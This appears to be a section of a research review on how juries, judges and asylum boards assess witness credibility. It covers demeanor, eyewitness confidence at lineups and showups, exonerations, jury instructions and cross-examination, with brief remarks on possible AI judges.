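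Jurors may not understand expert testimony well enough to judge it. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed mock jurors a civil trial about whether a chemical had caused an illness. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive when he used complicated language but made little difference when he spoke plainly. Jurors who can't follow an argument probably rely on the expert's credentials instead. This experiment used a single fictional case, so the finding is less secure than the one on speech style.

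Audio quality can affect how credible a witness seems. *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court* (Bild, Redman and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments in which people heard witness accounts in good or poor audio. Listeners rated witnesses with poor audio as less credible in two of the experiments. Listeners also remembered less of what those witnesses said and gave it less weight in deciding guilt. Witnesses who testify by video link from a cheap laptop are at a disadvantage unrelated to their honesty.

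Visible behavior has also changed verdicts in mock trials. *Handle with care* (Chalmers, Leverick and Munro, 2022) describes an experiment in which jurors were less likely to convict when an eyewitness looked away while testifying. In an Australian honors thesis, *Demeanour, Inconsistencies and Juror Judgement*, Thomas (2018) found that a witness's demeanor affected ratings of guilt, while contradictions planted in the testimony did not.

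A transcript would still give an AI judge a witness's hedges, trivial details, jargon and credentials, and poor audio could affect the judge by causing transcription errors.

### How juries talk about witnesses

Most of these experiments measure verdicts or ratings, so researchers have to infer the jurors' reasons. Chalmers and colleagues could hear jurors give their reasons during deliberation. They showed 863 members of the Scottish public, in 64 juries, an hour-long filmed trial with actors and a real judge's directions. Half of the juries saw a stabbing case in which the accused claimed self-defense, outside a bar, and half saw a rape case in which the accused said the sex was consensual. Each jury then deliberated for up to 90 minutes. The table gives the number of juries in which someone used each feature to judge credibility.

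| Feature discussed | Assault juries (of 32) | Rape juries (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Motive to lie | 29 | 27 |
| Fit with other evidence | 19 | 31 |
| Level of detail | 18 | 21 |
| Consistency within the testimony | 17 | 12 |
| Body language | 23 | 25 |
| Nervousness | 15 | 12 |
| Level of emotion | 3 | 24 |
| Confidence of delivery | 4 | 7 |
| Hesitation | 6 | 5 |

All 64 juries discussed the content of the testimony, and 50 compared it with other evidence, which is a sound way to assess it. But 48 juries also discussed body language. Jurors cited averted eyes, fidgeting hands and licked lips as signs of lying, often confidently. One juror who claimed to know about body language doubted a man accused of rape because he "looked to the left quite a bit." Some jurors repeated the judge's reminder that anyone might be nervous in court, but false beliefs about body language were more common.

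The judge had also told the jurors, following standard Scottish practice, that they could consider body language, so the study can't show how often they would have raised it unprompted. Because the study didn't vary the witnesses' delivery, it can't show how many verdicts delivery changed.

Only 11 juries mentioned confidence, although it is the feature that most reliably changes verdicts in experiments. Perhaps it matters less once people deliberate. It may also sway jurors without anyone mentioning it, by making the testimony seem stronger. If so, a jury's stated reasons, or an AI judge's, would be a poor guide to whether confidence had influenced the verdict.

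Jurors also misused reliable markers of credibility, such as detail and consistency. In the rape trial, the complainer (the Scottish term for an alleged victim) gave a detailed account that matched her injuries. Many jurors counted this in her favor, but others thought she was too precise for a trauma victim, or suggested that she had made up a story to fit the bruises. One juror in an assault trial found reasonable doubt partly because the victim said he and his girlfriend had gone out at seven, while she said seven-thirty. A fact-finder who compares accounts still has to judge which differences matter.

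The rape juries were almost the only ones to consider emotion. The actor playing the complainant was visibly upset, and jurors variously found her convincing, not upset enough, or a good actress. Two meta-analyses cited by Chalmers and colleagues found that mock jurors believe distressed complainants more than controlled ones, though anger or too much emotion can make complainants less credible. Trauma can also leave people emotionally flat, so expecting distress penalizes some truthful witnesses.

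Helm and Chen provide some evidence that people judge witnesses more accurately when they attend to content. Their participants judged identifications by real witnesses to a staged laptop theft, so the researchers knew which were correct. Participants believed too many of the identifications, but those who relied on what the witness said did better than those who drew inferences from her level of detail or manner. This is a correlation, and better judges may just reason differently. The task is hard even when no witness is lying. In an earlier study that Helm and Chen describe, people believed 73% of correct identifications and 49% of false ones. Being believed therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which would raise an even chance that the witness is right to 60%.

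### Professional judges

Seeing many witnesses might help judges resist the influence of confidence and delivery, though it doesn't make them better at detecting lies. The evidence on whether a witness's emotion affects them is mixed. One of the two meta-analyses found that it made no difference whether the people judging a rape complainant were untrained or were police officers, law students or judges. But in *Credibility of the Emotional Witness*, Wessel, Drevland and colleagues (2006) showed Norwegian judges a rape complainant's statement performed with different emotions, and the emotion did not affect how credible the judges found her. Judges may have learned not to expect a particular reaction from victims, which would be a narrower skill than telling which victims are truthful.

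### Whether mock jurors are a fair test

Mock jurors' votes have no consequences for a real defendant. In *The truth about jurors and body language*, Chalmers and Leverick replied to Thomas Ross QC, a Scottish lawyer who had objected to conclusions drawn from "pretend" jurors. The full study addresses this concern by noting that its participants were all eligible for real jury service and took the jurors' affirmation. Their discussions often became heated, some found the experience stressful, and several seemed to forget that the witnesses were actors.

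Mock jurors may be absorbed in a case, but they are not responsible for anyone's freedom. Higher stakes should make jurors try harder, which would help with some of these errors, such as forgetting to compare a confident account with the documents. More effort would not help a juror who believes that liars look to the left. Some of the jurors who wrongly convicted Ronald Cotton in a real trial later said that his facial expressions had influenced them.

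Other evidence from real juries is more encouraging. Chalmers and colleagues cite interviews with 575 jurors from 48 New Zealand trials. Most had assessed witnesses carefully and mainly on content, though a minority gave too much weight to discrepancies in a complainant's testimony. They also cite a study of 50 civil cases in Arizona, where jurors could submit questions and used almost half of them to try to cross-check what witnesses had said.

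Mock trials differ from real ones in both length and stakes, and the difference in length may matter more. In the experiment on averted eyes, mock jurors read a case outline and then saw or heard one witness for three minutes, without cross-examination. A single cue stands out more in three minutes of testimony than in a week of evidence, so mock trials are probably a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size in court.

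## Evidence from real cases on confident and credible witnesses

In a real case, both the witness and the defendant have something to lose, which no mock trial can reproduce. But case records seldom show whether the witness was right, so researchers study the few cases in which the truth came out later, or they estimate guilt from other evidence.

### What exonerations can show

The National Registry of Exonerations lists people whom American courts convicted and later cleared. Helm and Chen report that in May 2025 it listed 3,676 exonerations since 1989, of which 995 (27%) involved a mistaken identification. *Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the cases that DNA tests overturned, virtually all of the mistaken eyewitnesses were highly confident at trial. So jurors do convict innocent people on the word of confident but mistaken witnesses,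 even when they know that the verdict counts.

We can't tell from the Registry how often confident witnesses are wrong, because nobody counts the confident witnesses who were right. If all 995 witnesses were confident, the known errors would be about 1% of the total if juries had convicted on 100,000 confident identifications over the same period, and about 20% if they had convicted on 5,000. The true number of errors is also higher than 995, though we don't know by how much, since most wrongly convicted people have no DNA evidence to test and may never clear their names.

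The share of exonerations that involve eyewitnesses also depends on which errors people can discover. Garrett, a law professor, reviewed the first 250 DNA exonerations in the United States and found mistaken identifications in 190 (76%). That is far above the Registry's 27%, partly because DNA is most useful in sexual assaults by strangers, where the victim is often an eyewitness.

Lying witnesses contribute to wrongful convictions, as do honest, mistaken ones. MSUToday (2025) reports that perjury or false accusation was a factor in 72% of the exonerations in the Registry's 2024 annual report, and mistaken identification in 26%. A case can have several causes. These figures also lack a denominator.

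### Confidence at the first lineup

By the 2010s, several American courts had concluded that an eyewitness's confidence reveals little about her accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argued that the courts had mixed up two kinds of confidence. They agreed that jurors should ignore how sure a witness is at trial. But they held that her confidence at the first lineup is very informative if the police meet five conditions, which they call "pristine":

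- The lineup has only one suspect, and the rest are fillers, people the police know to be innocent.
- The suspect does not stand out from the fillers.
- The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer running the lineup does not know which person is the suspect.
- The officer records the witness's confidence as soon as she makes her choice.

In 15 experiments, adults saw a staged crime or a target person and then tried to pick the culprit or target out of a fair lineup. When witnesses rated their confidence at 0 to 20 on a 100-point scale, 63.7% of the suspects they identified were guilty. At 90 to 100, the figure was 97.1% overall and at least 94% in every experiment. In most of these experiments, half of the lineups contained the culprit, so these rates correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.8 and 33. By comparison, an observer's judgment that someone is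 lying has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

The 97% figure leaves out witnesses who picked a filler. Wixted and Wells defend this by arguing that jurors already know the witness picked the suspect. Leaving these witnesses out also means that the figure is high partly because of the lineup. A witness who guesses in a fair six-person lineup picks a filler five times out of six, and the police know at once that she is wrong.

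High confidence is a much less reliable sign of accuracy when the lineup is unfair. In one experiment that Wixted and Wells describe, identifications at the top level of confidence were all correct with fair lineups, but only 80% were correct when the innocent suspect resembled the culprit more than the fillers did. In another, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. High-confidence identifications were about 66% accurate when only the suspect in the lineup had the feature, and about 86% accurate when everyone had it or the researchers had covered it up. Even 86% is well below the usual result, and Wixted and Wells found no obvious reason for the difference.

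Accuracy also depends on how often the police put the culprit in the lineup. If only one lineup in ten contained the culprit, a likelihood ratio of 33 would make a highly confident identification right about 79% of the time. The rate could be low in practice. In a study of 306 Northern California lineups in which the witness chose someone, the police had no prior evidence against the suspect in 40% of cases and minimal evidence in another 30%.

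Police lineups seem to show the same pattern as the experiments, though accuracy has to be estimated indirectly. In 2013 the Houston police ran 348 lineups with officers who did not know who the suspect was. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. If witnesses mistakenly pick an innocent suspect no more often than any one of the five fillers, about three of the 72 suspects picked were innocent. The other 69 identifications, or 96%, would be correct. In a smaller study in Hennepin County, Minnesota, witnesses who identified a stranger quickly and with certainty picked the suspect 25 times out of 26.

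The Houston estimate depends on the lineups having been fair. The researchers tested 30 of them by giving people who had not seen the crime a description of the suspect, and these people picked him 18% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. But a suspect can resemble the culprit in ways that a description leaves out. Michael McAlister, who looked strikingly like the real attacker, spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault after police found him through a composite sketch made with the victim's help. If Houston witnesses mistakenly picked innocent suspects twice as often as a typical filler, accuracy would fall only to about 91%.

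### How confidence grows

Wixted and Wells argue that a witness's early confidence reflects how strongly a face matches her memory. In a fair lineup, usually only the culprit's face matches strongly enough to make her feel sure. Later, she may feel sure for other reasons. If an officer tells her that another witness chose the same man, her confidence rises although her memory of the crime is no better.

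In experiments, a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses by about one standard deviation. A mistaken witness who would otherwise have had average confidence ends up more confident than roughly 84% of those who heard no such remark. The effect on accurate witnesses is smaller, so feedback narrows the confidence gap between accurate and mistaken witnesses and makes confidence a less useful guide to accuracy.

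Experimenters in these studies ask witnesses how confident they were *when they made the choice*, before the remark, so the feedback changes what witnesses remember about their own certainty. It also leads them to report that they had a better view and paid closer attention. Most witnesses deny that the remark affected them, but they are affected just as much as those who admit it.

Jennifer Thompson, for example, hesitated over the photographs for nearly five minutes before saying of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy." In 2000 she wrote in the New York Times that she had been completely confident. If a lawyer had asked her at trial whether she had been sure from the start, she might well have sincerely but wrongly said yes.

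Besides feedback, expecting cross-examination and preparing for it also makes witnesses more confident, presumably because rehearsal makes the memory more vivid. Seeing the same suspect at a lineup, a hearing and a trial can have the same effect, because his face becomes more familiar each time. In one experiment, the people running a lineup were told to follow a script exactly, but witnesses were still more confident when they chose the person the administrator believed was guilty.

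Witnesses can also be asked about their confidence too early. Nguyen, Abed and Pezdek (2018), in *Postdictive confidence (but not predictive confidence) predicts eyewitness memory accuracy*, showed volunteers 20 faces and asked, after each, how likely they were to recognize it later. These forecasts were a poorer guide to accuracy than the confidence the volunteers stated after each answer in the memory test. A witness who tells an officer at the scene "I'd know him anywhere" is therefore not making the kind of statement Wixted and Wells mean.

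Many police forces have not met the five conditions. Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey in which American agencies reported that the officer knew who the suspect was in 60% of photo lineups and 92% of live ones. That survey is more than a decade old, and practice has changed in some places. Indiana passed its first eyewitness identification law in 2025, according to the Innocence Project's *The Breakthrough Policy Wins We Secured That Shaped 2025*. The law requires fillers who match the witness's description and a warning that the culprit may be absent. It also addresses the witness's confidence at the time of the identification.

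### What the critics dispute

Berkowitz and colleagues accept that confidence at trial is a bad guide to accuracy and that early doubt is a warning sign. But they dispute the claim that high confidence at the first lineup outweighs everything else in a case. Wixted came close to making that claim when he testified before a New York jury in 2019.

They particularly object to using the DNA exonerations as support. Citing Garrett's work, Wixted and Wells wrote that witnesses had at first identified most of the misidentified exonerees with low confidence. Garrett, one of the critics, had obtained trial records for 161 of the cases. In 34, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first. In 64, they had initially picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, and in 15 they had said they never saw the culprit's face. Some cases had more than one of these problems, and 91 (57%) had at least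 one.

That leaves 70 cases in which the trial record contains no such warning. The witnesses may have been sure from the start, or nobody may have asked. Only four of the 161 cases had a record of the whole identification procedure. For the others, the evidence depends on what witnesses remembered at trial, after any feedback had already influenced them. The critics seem right on this point. The exonerations show that courts often missed an early warning, but they can't show that highly confident witnesses at a first lineup are rarely wrong.

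The critics also doubt that the first lineup is the first test of memory. They examined 703 exonerations involving mistaken identification and found that in 46% of them an eyewitness's memory first made the person a suspect, as when a victim spots someone in the street. They imagine a shop clerk who sees a mugshot in a newspaper, decides that this is the man who punched him, and then confidently picks the same man from a lineup. The police could follow all five rules for that lineup and still record confidence that came from seeing the newspaper.

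In some later experiments, highly confident witnesses were not very accurate even when the lineups were fair. For example, in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) showed 1,055 children and adults a theft through virtual reality headsets, with the two thieves in view for either 6 or 34 seconds, and followed the recommended lineup procedures. When children said they were "very sure," the suspect they identified was guilty only about 56% of the time. Adults made only eight choices at that level of confidence, too few for the researchers to calculate a rate, and all eight were of innocent fillers.

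This result is weaker evidence against Wixted and Wells than it first appears, because they limited their claim to adults and named children as a likely exception. The children's 56% is based on just 22 correct identifications, and everyone's memory of the thieves was poor, possibly because the video looked blurred in the headset. The adults mostly behaved as well-calibrated witnesses should and did not claim to be sure. Still, Moore and colleagues list other studies in which confident adults were less than 95% accurate, including when the culprit was far away or when several viewing conditions were poor at once. In a real case, nobody can measure how weak the witness's memory was.

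Other researchers think the five conditions are too strict. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund argued that confidence can indicate accuracy even when the police don't meet all five, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*.

### Showups in the field

In a showup, the police show the witness a single suspect, often within minutes or hours of the crime. There are no fillers, so a mistaken witness can't reveal her mistake by choosing one. More than 60% of American police agencies use showups.

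In *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026) first tested live showups at a science festival. 229 visitors watched an actor for ten seconds, then saw either the same actor or a similar one about five minutes later. All 72 visitors who said the person was "definitely" the one they had seen were right. Conditions were easy, though, and no one's freedom was at stake.

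They then collected 153 real showups from Denver and Hartford in which police had written down witnesses' own words about how sure they were. To estimate guilt, they had two retired prosecutors rate the other evidence in each case, including physical evidence and the suspect's statements, from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong). They treated suspects with ratings of 4 or 5 as probably guilty and those with 1 or 2 as probably innocent, and dropped 11 cases with ratings in between.

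| Witness's answer | Weak evidence | Strong evidence | Share with strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely not the person | 13 | 4 | 24% |
| Possibly the person | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| Probably the person | 1 | 35 | 97% |
| Definitely the person | 7 | 72 | 91% |

Confidence and evidence clearly go together, but the evidence was strong in 81% of all these cases, so the 91% among witnesses who said "definitely" is only a modest increase. Witnesses said "definitely" in 63% of the strong cases and 26% of the weak ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4. A firm "no" was more informative, since it was about 14 times as common in the weak cases as in the strong ones. These figures are rough because there were only 27 weak cases.

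Strength of evidence is also an imperfect measure of guilt, because a guilty suspect may leave few traces and the evidence against an innocent one may look strong. The bigger problem is that the ratings were not independent of the identification. The rating scale has a category for identification information, and the prosecutors' files included how each case had ended, which a confident witness could have influenced. Police may also search harder for evidence once a witness says she is certain. Confidence and evidence could therefore agree to some extent even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy. The study is reasonable support for recording what witnesses say at showups, but a court can't use it to determine how often a witness who is certain is right.

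### Credibility findings in asylum cases

In asylum cases, the applicant's story may be the only evidence, and proof such as a DNA test rarely emerges later. Researchers can therefore study what asylum boards write about credibility but not how often the boards are correct.

Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions*, examined 273 published decisions of the Danish Refugee Appeals Board to see whether each one assessed the applicant's credibility and, if so, whether it went for or against the applicant. Applications that the Immigration Service rejects go to the Board automatically, and its decisions are final.

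Credibility proved hard to define. The researchers describe credibility assessment as a poorly understood process on which neither practitioners nor scholars agree. This is partly because a board must decide both which facts it accepts and whether those facts put the applicant at enough risk to qualify for protection. Written decisions often don't separate these questions, and in some the board accepts one part of a story while rejecting another.

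In one case the Board gave protection to a 16-year-old Somali citizen who had grown up in Yemen. The Board wrote that, on the information in the case, it had to conclude that she had never been to Somalia and had no family there, but its decision did not call her credible. Two refugee law experts read this conclusion as a positive finding but were only moderately sure that it was a credibility assessment.

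The same two experts worked out a shared definition using 73 decisions, then labeled another 200 separately. They disagreed on only four, though both had been highly confident in three of those. So a careful definition can make the Board's findings fairly easy to classify. But Board members did not have the researchers' definition when they wrote the decisions.

Of the 72 decisions that granted asylum, 58 contained a positive credibility finding, 14 contained no finding, and none contained a negative one. Of the 199 refusals, 132 contained a negative finding, 40 contained no finding, and 27 contained a positive one. When the Board ruled on the merits in this sample, it refused every applicant it found not credible and often refused applicants it found credible. In about one decision in five, the applicant could not learn from the text whether the Board had believed her.

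The researchers also had language models label the decisions. A majority vote over 15 combinations of model and prompt matched the experts on 96% of the 200 test cases. Labeling a board's written decision is much easier than deciding whether an applicant is telling the truth.

The Danish data don't show how much the result depends on who hears the case. The experts agreed closely on what the Board wrote, but two panels might still have reached opposite findings about the same applicant. Board members do sometimes disagree. In the Somali case, only a majority agreed that Yemen could not count as the applicant's first country of asylum, though the dispute was about her legal position there, not her honesty. To measure variation in credibility findings, researchers would have to give several panels the same file, or compare panels that receive cases at random.

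### Recording confidence before it changes

The eyewitness research supports treating confidence as evidence of accuracy only if someone records it when the witness first answers, before coaching or feedback. Even then, confidence can mislead if the question suggested an answer or the memory was very weak. The same rule should apply beyond lineups. An asylum applicant, for example, appears before the Danish Board after the Immigration Service has rejected her claim. By then she may know which parts of her story officials doubted and have gone over them many times, so both certainty and new hesitation are poor evidence of whether she is right.

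An AI judge working from a trial transcript would mostly see how confident witnesses were by the time they testified. It would also need the witness's first answer, word for word, and a record of what she had seen and heard about the suspect beforehand. The trial testimony in Cotton's case would show a model that Thompson was certain, but not that she had earlier hesitated for five minutes. Separate experiments are needed to test whether a model's own statements of confidence are informative.

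## Experiments on cross-examination and jury instructions

The main safeguards against a convincing but mistaken witness during a trial are questioning by the opposing lawyer and a warning from the judge to the jury. Either may make jurors more skeptical of all witnesses or better at telling which ones are accurate.

Suppose jurors hear 100 accurate witnesses and 100 mistaken ones, and believe 70 of the accurate witnesses and 50 of the mistaken ones. They make 80 errors, 30 by rejecting accurate witnesses and 50 by believing mistaken ones. If a warning makes them believe 20 fewer witnesses in each group, they still make 80 errors, 50 by rejecting accurate witnesses and 30 by believing mistaken ones. If the warning makes them believe 20 fewer mistaken witnesses but just as many accurate ones, they make 60 errors. Convictions drop in both cases, so a researcher who counts only convictions can't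 tell which has happened.

Researchers usually test a safeguard, such as cross-examination or a jury instruction, with a 2×2 design. Four groups of mock jurors each see either a strong or a weak version of the same case, with or without the safeguard. Researchers then compare the gap between the strong-case and weak-case conviction rates with and without the safeguard. If both rates fall and the gap stays the same, the safeguard has only made jurors more skeptical. If the gap widens, it has made them more sensitive to the quality of the evidence.

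### Warnings about eyewitnesses

In July 2012 the New Jersey courts released a long jury instruction on eyewitnesses, based on decades of memory research. It covers stress, distance, lighting, weapons and disguises, and cautions that a witness's confidence alone may not show she is reliable. Barry Scheck of the Innocence Project predicted that it would "revolutionize" how juries examine identifications.

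Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested the New Jersey instruction on 335 mock jurors, who watched a filmed murder trial of about 35 minutes that depended on one eyewitness. In the version with strong identification evidence, the officer running the photo lineup did not know who the suspect was, warned the witness that the culprit might be absent and showed her eight photographs. In the version with weak evidence, the officer knew who the suspect was, gave no warning, showed five photographs and told the witness she had chosen correctly. The judge then read either the New Jersey instruction or a short standard one modeled on Florida's.

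With the standard instruction, 26% of jurors convicted in the strong case and 23% in the weak one. With New Jersey's instruction, the rates were 12% and 9%. Both rates fell by 14 points and the gap stayed at three, although the instruction mentions several of the flaws built into the weak lineup. With only about 84 jurors in each group, the margin of error on the change in the gap is roughly 16 points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest gain in sensitivity, but its result is hard to reconcile with a very large one.

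Papailiou and colleagues point out that the instruction might still be an improvement for anyone who thinks convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one. But a court that wants fewer convictions overall could also get them by requiring stronger proof.

An older American warning, the *Telfaire* instruction of the 1970s, did worse in an experiment by Greene. It cut convictions in the strong case from 41% to 7% and left them at 3% in the weak case, so jurors who heard it barely distinguished between the two. Researchers have since tried to improve such instructions by simplifying them, providing them in writing, changing the judge's manner and making them interactive. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* (Wise, Sartori and colleagues, 2014) reports that none of these changes made jurors more sensitive.

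Two other kinds of guidance have done better. Pawlenko and colleagues showed students 24 slides on how to assess an identification before they read about a murder trial. Convictions fell when the case was weak and rose when it was strong, and general skepticism could not have produced that rise. In *Evaluating witness testimony*, Helm (2021) tested what she calls a training direction, which explains why false memories form and gives examples from research, whereas an ordinary direction only states that honest witnesses can be wrong. Her 411 British participants read a short case based on that of Sam Hallam, whose murder conviction the Court of Appeal quashed in 2012. In the weak version, one witness named the defendant only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other named him only after hearing his name from the first.

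The table gives the conviction rates from all four experiments. The comparison groups heard a standard instruction or none.

| Guidance | Weak case, comparison group | Weak case, with guidance | Strong case, comparison group | Strong case, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Telfaire* instruction | 3% | 3% | 41% | 7% |
| New Jersey instruction | 23% | 9% | 26% | 12% |
| Slides | about 30% | 16% | about 30% | 55% |
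| Training direction | 41% | 24% | 72% | 73% |

Helm's result looks like a sensitivity effect, because the gap grew from 31 points to 50. But that increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.096), so chance remains a plausible explanation. Her participants also had an easier task than those in the New Jersey experiment, who had to notice details of police procedure in a half-hour film. Hers separated the two cases well even without help, and her direction taught them about the specific kind of memory error in the weak case. Even so, about a quarter of those who received the direction convicted in the weak case, where all eight memory experts she consulted would have acquitted.

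It is not clear why the New Jersey instruction made jurors skeptical of everyone. It took 15 minutes to read, a large part of a short trial, and it often gives no thresholds. Jurors learn that "high" stress harms memory, for example, but not how much stress is high. Papailiou and colleagues also suggest that jurors took the instruction as a hint from the judge that this particular witness was unreliable. They cite an experiment in which an expert called by one side made jurors more sensitive to the quality of an identification, while an expert appointed by the court only made them more skeptical. People may accept a neutral authority's argument without examining it as they would a partisan's. But Helm's direction also came from a judge, and it did not lower convictions in the strong case. This may be partly because her participants read it before they knew anything about the witnesses, so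 it was less likely to sound like a comment on them.

Papailiou and colleagues propose that judges read the warning about lineups only when the police ran the lineup poorly. Convictions would then fall only in the weak cases, but the judge would have to tell good lineups from bad, and judges might not be much better at that than jurors. A developer who instructs an AI judge to be wary of confident claims should run the same four-way comparison, because either effect could lead it to accept fewer claims.

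### How witnesses respond to cross-examination

Cross-examination can change what a witness says as well as how the fact-finder judges it. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (Valentine and Maras, 2011), 22 students watched a video of a staged theft and reported what they had seen. About four weeks later, they were cross-examined by a trainee barrister who knew that changes to their accounts on four points would help an imaginary client. Of the students, 73% changed their accounts on at least one of these points, 14% on three, and none on all four. They abandoned correct answers as well as wrong ones, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26%. Because everyone in this small experiment was cross-examined, it can't show how much accuracy the students would have lost over four weeks anyway.

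The research on children is more extensive. *Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews a series of experiments that began when Zajac and Hayne took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the children about the visit, ending with four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, in an interview that imitated cross-examination, an interviewer used tactics from real court transcripts to try to talk each child out of all four answers, true or not, with remarks such as "I think someone just told you to say that."

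In that second interview, 85% of the children changed at least one answer and a third changed all of them. They were as likely to change a correct answer as a wrong one, and their final answers were no more accurate than chance. Nine- and ten-year-olds resisted better and were more likely to change wrong answers than correct ones, but they still changed 43% of their correct answers.

Pressure can make a witness less accurate overall even if she is more likely to change her wrong answers than her right ones, because she usually starts with more right answers. Suppose that 80 of her 100 yes-or-no answers are right at first, and that under pressure she reverses 40% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. She keeps 48 right answers and gains 12, for a total of 60. A changed answer is then weak evidence that the original was wrong, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. For the younger children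 in Zajac and Hayne's experiment, the ratio was about 1, so a changed answer didn't indicate whether the original was right or wrong.

Later experiments help explain why cross-examination made children less accurate. When O'Neill and Zajac repeated the original questions to some children, accuracy also fell, but it fell several times more after cross-examination. In another study, a different adult asked the questions again a week after the cross-examination, and accuracy returned to its earlier level. The children had remembered what happened but had given in to the questioner. When a witness backs down under pressure, a court would therefore do well to have someone neutral ask her again later.

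Difficult questions probably contribute too. Perry and colleagues interviewed children and teenagers about a video, using either plain questions or "lawyerese," with double negatives and several parts to a question. More than 90% correctly judged whether they had understood a plain question. When they believed they had understood a question in lawyerese, they were right only 54% of the time. A fact-finder may then mistake an answer to a misunderstood question for a change of story.

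These experiments mostly use honest witnesses, whereas the traditional argument for cross-examination is that it exposes liars. *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* describes a test of that argument in which adults coached some children to invent a misdeed or to deny one they had seen. Coached children told the truth more often under cross-examination than in a second round of ordinary questions. But cross-examination also led uncoached children to take back true allegations. Pressure makes witnesses change their first answer, which is useful only if there was good reason to think that answer was false.

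In *Evidence in court*, Wheatcroft and Ellison (2012) had a practicing barrister cross-examine 60 adults in a mock courtroom. The half who had received a booklet explaining cross-examination gave more correct answers and made fewer errors than the rest. Explaining the procedure is also probably less likely than rehearsing the testimony to inflate a mistaken witness's confidence.

### Judging eyewitnesses after cross-examination

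Even if cross-examination makes witnesses less accurate, watching it might help a jury decide whom to believe. In an early experiment by Wells and colleagues, published in 1979, some eyewitnesses answered mild, open-ended questions, while others faced an adversarial questioner who tried to draw out contradictions and sometimes slipped in a false premise, such as a jacket the culprit had not worn. People who watched the adversarial questioning were better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. A false premise is a small test of memory, because the questioner knows the right answer.

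Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, tested whether cross-examination helps people evaluate witnesses who were praised for their lineup choice. Their 128 student witnesses watched a man switch bags at an airport and then picked someone from a lineup, which contained the culprit for half of them. The experimenter told some of them, "Good job! You got the guy." All then testified on video, and a cross-examiner asked whether anyone had commented on their choice and whether the comment might have affected their testimony. Another 128 people judged the witnesses, half after seeing only the direct examination and half after also seeing the cross-examination.

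When witnesses had received no feedback, viewers believed 70% of the accurate ones and 33% of the mistaken ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. When witnesses had received feedback, viewers believed 68% of the accurate ones and 57% of the mistaken ones, and the ratio dropped to about 1.2. Under cross-examination, every witness who had received feedback admitted it, and 92% eventually accepted that it might have influenced them. But the cross-examination made no significant difference to viewers' judgments. Viewers who saw only the direct examination of witnesses who had received feedback believed 64% of the accurate ones and 53% of the mistaken ones. Viewers who also saw the cross-examination believed 72% and 61%, so the gap was 11 points either way.

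These questioners followed a script and never interrupted, so a more hostile lawyer might have had more effect. But asking the same questions more aggressively would not necessarily have helped viewers tell which witnesses were wrong, because accurate and mistaken witnesses had heard the same remark and could both admit it. Viewers could see that the testimony was contaminated, but they did not know how sure each witness had been before the remark.

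### Questioning experts

Jurors often can't tell whether an expert witness's method is sound. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court gave federal judges the job of keeping unreliable science out of court. If a judge admits weak science, cross-examination is supposed to expose it.

Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* describes how Chorn and Kovera tested this question in 2019. Their 192 mock jurors heard a psychologist testify about an intelligence test. The researchers varied how consistent the test's results were and whether the psychologist knew what score to expect, which can bias scoring. In some versions, a well-informed lawyer asked her about these points, and she admitted any problems. The questions did not help jurors tell the good test from the bad ones.

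In two earlier studies, cross-examination taught jurors about a missing control group. Chorn and Kovera suggest that ordinary people are more familiar with this flaw than with the effect of a professional's expectations on a test score. Most people can see that a study of a headache pill proves little if nobody checked how many headaches go away without it. It is less obvious why expectations would change a score, and a short admission on the witness stand may not explain it well enough.

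Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from a particular gun, and scientific bodies have criticized the certainty of their testimony. *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020) reports two experiments on such testimony. Researchers have since repeated the second with language models as the jurors. In the first, with 1,420 participants, guilty verdicts were three times as common when the examiner declared a "match" as when the result was inconclusive, according to a 2020 summary by CSAFE, an American forensic statistics center. More cautious wording, such as a match to "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty," made no difference. Guilty verdicts fell only when the examiner said that the defendant's gun could not be excluded, and they were still twice as common as with an inconclusive result.

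The second experiment added cross-examination for some of its 1,260 participants, which changed neither their verdicts nor their view of the testimony. Because the sample was large, this result makes a sizable skepticism effect unlikely, at least for people reading a case summary. But the experiment varied the expert's conclusion, not the quality of the work behind it, so it did not directly test whether cross-examination helps jurors recognize poor work.

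Cooper, Scanlon and Shooter (2025), in *Juror Certainty about Firearms Evidence*, did find an effect. Their 114 participants were less certain about an examiner's statements after a cross-examination that mentioned criticism of the field, and further questions from the examiner's own side did not restore their certainty. They rated their certainty but did not choose a verdict, and a rating can drop without changing anyone's vote. The quality of the evidence was again the same throughout, so their certainty might have fallen just as much for an excellent examiner.

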